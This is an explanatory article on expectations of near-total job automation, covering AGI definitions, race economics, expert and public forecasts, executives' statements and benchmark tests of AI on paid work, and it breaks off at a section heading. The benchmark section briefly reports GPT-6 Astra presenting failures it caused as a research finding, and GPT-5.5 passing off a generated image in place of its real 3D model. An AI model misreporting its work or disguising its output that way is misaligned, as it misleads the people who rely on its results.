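# Expectations of near-total job automation and the race to achieve it

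## What near-total automation means and why it looks like a prize

Near-total automation means that machines can do almost all paid work, mental and physical, at least as well and as cheaply as people, and that employers use them to do it. No economy has come close to it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks in particular trades, and new kinds of work grew up around them. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that six in ten jobs in 2018 were in professions that had not existed in 1940. Some people who build and fund artificial intelligence expect it to break this pattern, and some of them are trying to be the first to achieve near-total automation. They include leading figures at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

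### Tasks, occupations, costs and jobs

People who say that AI "will do most jobs" may mean that it will be able to do most tasks, that it will be able to do whole occupations, that it will be cheap enough to use in place of people, or that employers will actually replace people with it.

Automating a whole occupation is much harder than automating many of its tasks. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, estimated that then-existing technology could, with adaptation, automate about half of the activities in the world's paid work, but fewer than 5% of occupations in full. If an occupation consists of twenty tasks and AI has an independent 95% chance of managing each, it has only about a 36% chance of managing all twenty. In practice the chance would be higher, because a system that can do one task can often do similar ones, but a few tasks that AI can't do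 are enough to keep a person in the job. Tawil gives the example of a portfolio manager, who could easily hand over the sorting of emails but not the client relationships. Tasks also depend on one another. The manager may want to work through a financial model personally to learn its assumptions.

Whether a job is automated depends on cost as well as on what AI can do. An employer compares the worker's wage with the cost of running the AI and checking its work. Checking can be expensive because, as Tawil points out, a model that is right 99% of the time may still need someone to review everything it produces. These costs are much easier to justify for the work of leading lawyers, who bill more than $1,000 an hour, than for a low-paid job that would also need a robot.

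Even cheap and capable AI replaces no one until employers use it, and licensing rules, unsettled liability and old software all slow them down. Factories took more than forty years to reorganize around electricity. But people can also lose their jobs long before a machine can do their whole occupation. Tawil imagines a shop where four checkout kiosks and one supervisor replace four cashiers. Three of the four jobs are gone, even though the supervisor still does work that no kiosk can do. Tawil adds that the evidence on real kiosks is mixed. Evidence that AI can do a task is therefore weak evidence about employment in either direction, and near-total automation requires AI that is capable, cheap and actually used.

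### How AGI became a statement about labor

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. The phrase began among researchers. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, proposed it as a book title for a group who felt that "artificial intelligence" had come to cover even spam filters. They wanted a single system that could handle many kinds of problems.

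In its charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* covered in April 2018, OpenAI redefined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing whether a system meets this definition requires comparing it with humans at the work employers pay for. The definition is still weaker than near-total automation. It requires most work, not almost all of it, and sets no condition on cost or use, so a lab could build a system that meets it without any employer replacing workers.

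OpenAI has not kept to one meaning of AGI. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, the company uses the term for systems "generally smarter than humans". Its chief executive restated the company's aims in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), keeping the mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but did not define AGI. That September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the "AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange from a press report and concludes that AGI is now a marketing term.

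Huxiu contrasts OpenAI's economic test for AGI with the AI researcher François Chollet's emphasis on how efficiently a system learns, DeepMind's profile of cognitive abilities and Anthropic's interest in how far AI speeds up research. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, while Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly general system would learn far more from far less. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" therefore means little unless the forecaster defines AGI.

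A related term, transformative AI, refers to AI that changes economic growth or human prospects at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* lists several rival thresholds for this term too. One is close to near-total automation, with AI accounting for most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.

### Four beliefs and a sum

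Companies selling a machine that outperforms people at most paid work could earn much of the money that employers worldwide now spend on wages. Whether racing to build it makes sense depends on four beliefs: that it can be built soon, that it will be able to do nearly all work, that whoever builds it first will keep much of the gain, and that someone else will build it anyway.

The case weakens if any one of these assumptions is wrong. If the technology is thirty years off, a company loses little by starting later, and the chips it buys today will be obsolete by then. If AI covers only part of most jobs, it will sell as a useful tool, but people will still earn wages for the rest of the work. If the leader cannot keep the gain, customers get most of it through lower prices, and following may be cheaper than leading. And if nobody else would build it, a company that waits loses only time,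 which it could spend making the system safe.

The charter contains an early form of the last of these beliefs. In it, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. Altman's 2026 principles mention periods of working with "other AGI efforts" but include no promise to stop competing.

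*Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the announcement of a startup that aims to automate all work, puts wages at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. Suppose a company believes it has a 10% chance of building AI that can do all this work, and that success would let it keep 5% of worldwide wages as profit. Success would bring it $3 trillion a year. Since it gets nothing if it fails, its expected gain is $300 billion a year.

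| Change to the example | Wages | Chance of success | Share kept | Expected gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 trillion | 10% | 5% | $300 billion |
| AI can do only half of the work | $30 trillion | 10% | 5% | $150 billion |
| US wages only | $18 trillion | 10% | 5% | $90 billion |
| Success is unlikely | $60 trillion | 1% | 5% | $30 billion |
| Success is as likely as not | $60 trillion | 50% | 5% | $1.5 trillion |
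| Rivals compete most of the profit away | $60 trillion | 10% | 0.5% | $30 billion |
| One company dominates | $60 trillion | 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion |

Because the three figures are multiplied together, a tenfold cut in any of them cuts the result tenfold. They are not equally uncertain, and a rough check supports the wage figure. Labor's share of world GDP was 52.6% in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*. The International Monetary Fund projects world GDP of $123.6 trillion for 2026, as shown in Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. Multiplying the two gives about $65 trillion. This is a broad measure of wages because the definition in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) includes employers' social contributions and the labor income of the self-employed.

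The chance of success is far less certain, and reasonable people could put it at 1% or at 50%. The share of the wage bill that a lab would keep as profit is probably the least certain of all. If two labs sell equally good systems, customers will buy the cheaper one, and the price will fall toward the cost of running it. Profit could then be close to zero even if automation were total. Pitches to investors feature the huge wage bill, but the estimated prize depends mostly on an assumption about competition.

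Automation could also change the size of the wage bill. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why with a standard formula for a country's output: Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ. Here L is labor, K is capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Since a is less than 1, this amount falls as labor becomes more plentiful. If a is 0.6 and AI multiplies the supply of labor by ten while capital and technology stay the same, output and total pay for work both roughly quadruple. But machines then do nine tenths of the work, and a human wage drops to about 40% of what it was. On these assumptions the owners of the machines could collect more than today's whole wage bill, at least until competition between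 them brought the price down. The argument, which the article itself calls "not airtight", is sensitive to its assumptions. If capital grows in step with labor and a and b add up to exactly 1, wages do not fall, and better technology would raise them.

Delay also shrinks the prize. At an illustrative discount rate of 10% a year, an expected $300 billion a year that starts next year and never ends is worth $3 trillion today. The value falls to about $1.2 trillion if success is ten years away, and to about $450 billion if it is twenty years away. These figures assume that the leader keeps its lead forever. If rivals catch up after three years, the ten-year case is worth about $290 billion.

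The belief that someone else will do it anyway changes how much a company expects to lose by waiting, though it adds nothing to these sums. In the ten-year case, a company with no rivals that delays success by a year loses about 9% of the value, or roughly $105 billion, which it might well accept in return for a safer system. If a rival would use that year to take a permanent lead, the company loses all of the value.

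Economists call one version of this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by racing whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had all held back. In a simple example, two labs get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 point each if both race. A lab that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing scores higher against a rival that holds back (4 against 3) and against one that races (1 against 0), so both race and get 1. Not every race fits this pattern. If racing alone brought only 2 points, perhaps because a rushed system would endanger its owner too, each lab would do better to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

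### Who expects what

Tawil organizes the debate about AI and work around two questions: when AI will reliably complete many work tasks, and how many new jobs will appear.

- **The alarmed** answer "within five to ten years" and "weakly". Tawil puts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in this camp, along with Altman and the economist Anton Korinek.
- **The patient** expect reliable AI to take more than ten years, because systems remain brittle and organizations change slowly, and they think many workers will move into supervising it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold this view, as does the economist Daron Acemoglu.
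- **The excited** disagree among themselves about timing but see strong forces creating new work. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan are confident of it, while the economist David Autor regards it as possible if society uses AI well.

The patient reject the claim that near-total automation will come soon. The excited, in effect, reject the claim that it will cover nearly all work, since the new jobs they expect for people require something that people still do better or that customers prefer to get from them. Even the alarmed, as Tawil describes them, expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor, which is much less than near-total automation. These groups also don't indicate how their members act. Amodei and Altman both belong to the alarmed, and both run companies that build these systems.

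That mismatch is one reason to look at what people do as well as what they say. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring beliefs or wants from actions. One popular measure is capital expenditure, or capex, a company's spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centers and chips. A company earns capex back over years, if at all, so a large outlay is a bet on the future. But the same outlay can fit several beliefs. Altman attributes "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to a belief in universal prosperity, but a company that merely feared losing customers to a rival might buy just as much.

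Determining which of the four beliefs people hold, and whether they are right, takes several kinds of evidence. Forecasts and surveys record expectations directly, while employment figures and tests of AI on paid work help check them. Founders' writings and court documents provide evidence of motive. Capital spending and bond prices show how much money people will risk on their expectations, and experiments and surveys show how employers and workers react. Game theory can identify the conditions under which racing is the best response to a rival, but finding out whether those conditions hold requires examining what the companies, the United States and China have done.

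## Forecasts by experts, company leaders and the public

Any forecast about AI and work depends on how capable AI will become and how employers and workers will respond. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the two separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and respondents explained their forecasts in writing.

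### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030 and asked for the odds of each.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists' average odds |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews like a capable PhD student, do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff, drive anywhere a person can | 47% |
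| Rapid | Outperform every freelance programmer, paralegal and administrative worker, compress years of research into months or days, run a company like a highly competent chief executive, do housework better than most people | 14% |

AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people. The rapid scenario therefore comes close to meeting two of the conditions for near-total automation, capability and cost. It doesn't specify whether employers would use the machines, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or technical problems could delay adoption.

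Every group considered the rapid scenario the least likely. Superforecasters gave it a 12.6% chance and the public 18.1%. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62% chance and economists 61%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's short summary of the same study.

Since there is no agreed measure of AI progress, respondents had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would pick in 2030 as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers monthly surveys, and had asked it what share of panelists would choose each scenario. These shares are easy to misreport as probabilities. A forecaster who is sure that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate" does not think that rapid progress has a 30% chance. According to comments on *Introducing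 LEAP*, the institute made this mistake and later revised its account of the results. Karger and colleagues' question included an earlier panel's average answer (22.3% for "rapid"), which may have influenced the odds respondents gave.

### Work after rapid progress

At the start of 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. The median economist expects this labor force participation rate to fall to 61% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050, or to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Part of the decline to 55% has little to do with AI, since the population is aging and economists expect 59.2% even if AI progress is slow. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point gap between the slow and rapid scenarios, or roughly 10 million workers, to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute cites a Congressional Budget Office projection of about 62.2% for 2050. The yearly rate was last below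 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

| Group (medians) | Chance of rapid progress | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid | Yearly GDP growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 58% | 55% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 15% | 60% | 54% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 58% | 55% | 4.0% |
| Public | 19% | 60% | 58% | 4.5% |

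In the rapid scenario, the median economist also expects 6% unemployment in 2050. Together, the two medians imply that about 52% of adults would still have jobs twenty years after machines overtook people at most tasks, which is far from near-total automation. The economists' written reasons included the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, and aging populations.

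Some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile with the scenario. White-collar jobs, which Karger and colleagues define narrowly as business and analytical roles, made up 20.4% of the labor force in 2025. Economists expect that share to stay between 20% and 21% even if AI can outperform every paralegal and bookkeeper, while blue-collar work shrinks to 8% by 2050. Superforecasters expect white-collar work to fall to 16%, and AI experts expect it to fall to 18%. The economists may expect new office jobs to replace the old ones, or they may not have fully imagined the AI the scenario describes.

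A minority of forecasters had very different expectations from the medians. Fifteen economists thought that rapid progress would bring growth of at least 5% a year by 2030, and their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 47%. Among ten superforecasters who expected such growth, the median was 30%, about half of today's rate. Karger and colleagues also pooled all the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario and found a roughly one in seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050. They grouped everything below that level together, so the pooled figures don't include a separate probability for a world with almost no paid work.

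### Where economists disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. Let Y be an outcome such as participation, S the scenario and F the forecaster. E stands for an average, V for a variance, and the vertical bar for "given". Then

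V(Y) = E[V(Y|S,F)] + E[V(E[Y|S,F]|S)] + E[V(E[Y|S]|F)] + V(E[E[Y|S]|F]).

In the order of the formula, the economists' forecasts of participation in 2050 divide up as follows:

| What the part measures | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 56.7% |
| Forecasters expecting different outcomes in the same scenario | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.5% |
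| Forecasters giving the scenarios different odds | 0.2% |

Economists disagree far more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about whether it will come. But most of the spread in their forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

The method could have produced the opposite result. Karger and colleagues work through an example in which forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, with growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance, with growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. In this example, the difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance. In the economists' actual forecasts for 2030, it accounts for only about 5% of the variance, because they expected growth to be fairly similar across the scenarios.

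Even extreme disagreement about the odds of the scenarios would not have reversed the result. Such disagreement can't contribute much if people think the scenarios lead to similar outcomes, and the published figures imply that economists on average expect participation in 2050 to be about 3.7 points lower with rapid progress than without it. If half of them had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain that it wouldn't come, the variance from that disagreement would have been about 3.4, compared with about 18 from disagreement within scenarios.

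A more serious problem is that two respondents may have imagined different AI capabilities when they read "rapid". The calculation would then count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the scenarios usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics. They concede that their scenarios may not capture the beliefs of people in the AI industry who expect the most extreme progress. The finding therefore applies to disagreements among economists, but perhaps not to those between economists and the founders of frontier labs.

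### A government "Manhattan Project"

Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if the US government spent 0.4% of GDP a year, about $120 billion, on speeding up AI. The program would fund companies and universities, create a federal agency and ease permits for data centers and power plants. A 0.7% sales tax would pay for it. The median economist thought this would add 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth up to 2030, or 0.2 points if progress was rapid anyway. An extra 0.3 points a year for five years would make the economy about 1.5% larger, or around $450 billion a year at today's size.

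No other policy in the survey had a larger forecast effect on growth. AI experts predicted a larger effect (0.5 points) than economists did, and superforecasters a smaller one (0.1). Some economists objected that the government would only be replacing private money, and five large technology companies had already spent about $448 billion on capital investment in 2025. The economists' median forecast was that the program would have no effect on participation. Several expected it to create jobs at first and remove them later.

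### Two questions, 69 years apart

In the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to perform every occupation better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

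An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the gap between the two dates should not reflect the time employers would need to adopt the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, nevertheless treats the later date as one that requires economic deployment.

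The gap between the task and occupation forecasts looks like an effect of how Grace and colleagues framed the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate probably led them to give later dates. For the task question, Grace and colleagues first asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They write that they don't know what explains the gap, which was also over sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

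A smaller change in wording also had a big effect. Some respondents named the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Neither 2047 nor 2116 alone adequately represents what AI researchers believe.

In early 2026 the review of forecasting methods still treated this as the latest large survey, but LEAP provides newer answers from a smaller panel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expects that agreement by 2050. AGI here must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows it to cost up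 to five times as much as human labor, and at that price employers would have little reason to replace people with it.

### How the dates moved

In Grace and colleagues' surveys, the predicted date for machines doing every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved thirteen years earlier. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now center on the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

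Individual forecasters have also changed their dates, sometimes to later ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of 2028 when it came out in April 2025, but by that November his estimate was around 2030. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks the forecasts of Kokotajlo and fourteen others, among them Amodei, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the forecasting site Metaculus, from about 2023 to April 2026. The comparison is loose because the title refers to automating "all" cognitive labor, the caption to fully automating "most" of it, and the chart's heading to AGI.

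By early 2026 there were signs that forecasters had begun to expect faster AI progress. LEAP members answered a short version of Karger and colleagues' survey that February. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, and the median AI expert gave it 23%, compared with 15%. The two surveys had different respondents, so the change may partly reflect who took part. Forecasts of jobs and growth hardly differed from those in the main study. If progress was rapid, LEAP's economists expected labor force participation of 55% in 2050. Its computer scientists expected 50%, and a quarter of them expected 30% or less.

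### What company leaders predicted

Some company leaders expected much faster change than any of these groups. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Altman wrote the next month that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear, but that there would also be great new wealth. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. His forecast was about tasks rather than whole jobs, and its 18 months end in August 2027.

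Amodei's two figures are hard to reconcile if white-collar work means only the business and analytical roles in Karger and colleagues' survey. Even if all of those jobs were entry-level, losing half of them would raise unemployment from about 4% to only about 14%. It could reach 20% if white-collar work included more occupations, or if the unemployed cut their spending and other jobs were lost as a result. Economists in the survey expected 6% unemployment in 2030 even with rapid progress.

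Experts do expect a narrower version of what Amodei described. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert expects the share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies who have at most a year's experience to stay near its current low. Some experts named AI as a cause.

### The change of tone in 2026

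In June 2026 the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (凤凰网, 2026) said that executives across the industry, including Amodei and Altman, were giving fewer warnings about unemployment and talking more about productivity and new opportunities. In July *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted Anthropic's Peter McCrory as saying that the company did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market".

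But Amodei did not withdraw the forecast. In a policy essay that June, he wrote that large and lasting job losses remained quite possible whatever governments did to reduce the harm, and might be inherent in a technology that reproduces human thinking so broadly. He devoted most of the essay to remedies, proposing wage insurance, tax breaks for companies that keep their staff and, if demand for human labor fell permanently, a basic income funded by taxes on companies and capital gains.

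The tone may have softened because the evidence had changed. McCrory's statement supports this, but it describes the present, while Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. Suppose that in May 2025 someone gave the forecast a 50% chance of being right, and thought clear effects had a 50% chance of appearing by July 2026 if it was right and a 10% chance if it was wrong. Seeing none by then should lower their confidence in the forecast to about 36%. That might justify milder language, but not dropping the subject. A lack of visible effects would be stronger evidence against Suleyman's forecast, which has a much shorter deadline.

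Another explanation is the companies' planned stock market listings, which a Business Insider report cited by 凤凰网 connected with the new emphasis on shared benefits. The timing fits, and a company about to sell shares has reason to avoid frightening customers and lawmakers. But a listing could also encourage bold claims, since investors might pay more for a company they expect to capture part of the world's wage bill. The planned listings also don't explain why Amodei published a new warning while the companies were preparing for them.

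Leaders may also have been reacting to a hostile public, but the evidence for this is thin. In Karger and colleagues' survey, 55% of the public supported a tax on the electricity that large AI operations use, compared with 31% of economists, and 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee. This suggests politicians could find support for restraining the industry. But the survey ended in February, so it can't show whether opinion turned against AI shortly before the leaders changed their tone. Both a worried public and a planned listing would lead executives to talk about sharing the gains, so their statements alone aren't enough to distinguish the two motives. The listings probably explain some of the change in emphasis, but there is much less reason to think that the leaders changed their underlying forecasts.

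In September Anthropic again published alarming numbers, outlining three levels of disruption to the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) took its headline figure, a loss of one in five within four years, from that work. The figure is a possible outcome, not a prediction, but it is hardly milder than Amodei's original warning. Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be a bigger loss only if those made up more than 40% of all white-collar jobs.

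On November 25, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) reported that Amodei had warned that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. "Some" is weaker than the "half" in his earlier forecast, though the word may be the outlet's own. If the five years start in November 2026, the deadline has moved from 2030 to 2031.

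### Who answers, and how often they are right

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey, and about 3% completed it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known names that included Nobel Prize winners. The respondents were younger and more often European than the economists on the invitation list. Karger and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for experience and region, which made little difference, but weighting cannot show what the other 97% would have said. People who publish dates for AGI are also an unusual group, because those who find the idea far-fetched have little reason to keep updating a forecast.

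Incentives are more likely to distort the forecasts of company leaders than those of survey respondents. A chief executive's forecast can attract investors, recruits or regulators, so it is weak evidence even of what the executive believes. The experts in the survey had less to gain from any particular answer. But Karger and colleagues paid them by the hour and gave prizes for good explanations, not for accuracy, so the experts lost nothing by being wrong.

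Some past forecasts of AI progress were too slow and others too fast. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 18 of their tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and researchers gave later dates for 15 of them in 2023. Neither record is much help in judging forecasts about employment. Superforecasters proved their skill mainly on geopolitical questions, and near-total automation has never happened, so nobody has a record of predicting it.

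Economists try to forecast AI's effects by looking at earlier technologies. Karger and colleagues displayed charts of past data prominently in their survey, and they acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to that data. History is a good guide if AI resembles electricity. If AI can also do the new jobs it creates, past recoveries in employment are much less relevant, and the economists who agree with each other would all be wrong. Their forecasts are therefore better evidence of what informed people expect than of what will happen.

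The 2030 figures will only partly settle which forecasts were right. Economists expect labor force participation that year to be 61.5% if AI progress is slow and about 59% if it is rapid, a smaller difference than the 3.2-point drop in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Amodei's original forecast is easier to check, because unemployment of 10% or more by May 2030, without an ordinary recession to explain it, would be well above what the median economist expected even from rapid progress.

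## Tests of AI on paid work and the employment record

Researchers already test whether AI can do the work that employers pay for by giving it real tasks or whole projects and asking people with experience of the work whether they would accept the result. Payroll records and labor surveys show whether employers are managing with fewer people. So far, AI has improved quickly on the tests but still fails often, and the employment data show little change outside one group of young workers.

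### Thousands of written tasks

The research group MIT FutureTech ran the broadest of these tests. Its paper, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), examines whether automation will come suddenly or gradually. In the "crashing waves" pattern, AI nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails above it, so each better model abruptly takes over a new range of longer tasks. In a "rising tide", success depends only weakly on length, and each new model does somewhat better at tasks of every length.

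The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They turned 6,648 of these tasks into about 12,000 specific examples, gave each example to five of 41 models, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with relevant work experience. A score of 7 out of 9 meant the answer was barely good enough for a manager to accept without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about half matched an average worker, and 27% were better than that.

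To measure the effect of length, Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β·log₁₀T,

where p is the chance of an acceptable answer, T is the time a person would need, α is a constant, and β shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They estimated β at −0.27. With that slope, a model that has a 60% chance of managing a one-hour task has about a 53% chance of managing a ten-hour one. The evaluation group METR had found a slope of −1.08 on software and research tasks, which would cut the chance at ten hours to 34%. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the kind of work explains the difference, since METR's tasks more often have one right answer. Outside programming, then, workers are less likely to find that AI has overtaken them from one year to the next.

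AI performance can improve gradually but still quickly, as when frontier models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will give acceptable answers to most of the tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. But their data end before the strong models of 2026, so the projection doesn't account for any speed-up since then.

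The models achieved these success rates under favorable conditions. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. The models did not have to find files, use a company's software or ask a customer questions. The highest success rate of any job family, 69%, was in installation, maintenance and repair, where the test covered only the paperwork, not the repairs. Up to late 2025, frontier models reached 80% success only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

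### Whole projects

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built a harder test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, product designs, animations, games and data analysis. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The AI's work passes if a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

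When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives the same top score. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so 15.8% probably understates what AI can do now.

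Part of the increase came from a better setup. The original agents could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and had a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. Two other new models with the same kind of critic but a $50 limit scored 8.3% and 6.3%. The sample is small. If the projects were a random draw from similar work, the 95% confidence interval around Fable 5's score would run from about 11% to 20%, which is still far above the launch score.

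Whether AI can complete a whole project depends more on the kind of work than on its length. Current models can finish hours of coding or digital art in minutes, but fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional. The Center for AI Safety found that longer projects don't fail more often, as they should if the number of steps alone explained the failures. Five steps with a 70% chance of success each would, however, give a 17% chance of finishing, which is close to Fable 5's score.

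Failures can also be hard to spot. For a bathroom redesign, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude, untextured 3D model. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of human ones, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human judges passed. An employer who buys such work therefore still needs someone who can inspect it.

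Even a perfect score on the index would not mean that AI could do nearly all remote work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a February 2026 review of the index and two similar tests, Brand and Burnham judged the tasks too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could replace a profession.

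The research organization Epoch AI tried to include more of the surrounding work by testing models on its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as employees do. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

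Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch's staff now partly automate chart-making, and Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next models also fell short of the employee standard. One small organization's experience may not carry over to others, but it shows how an organization can steadily hand small tasks to AI while models keep failing its tests.

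### Young workers, missing jobs and stable unemployment

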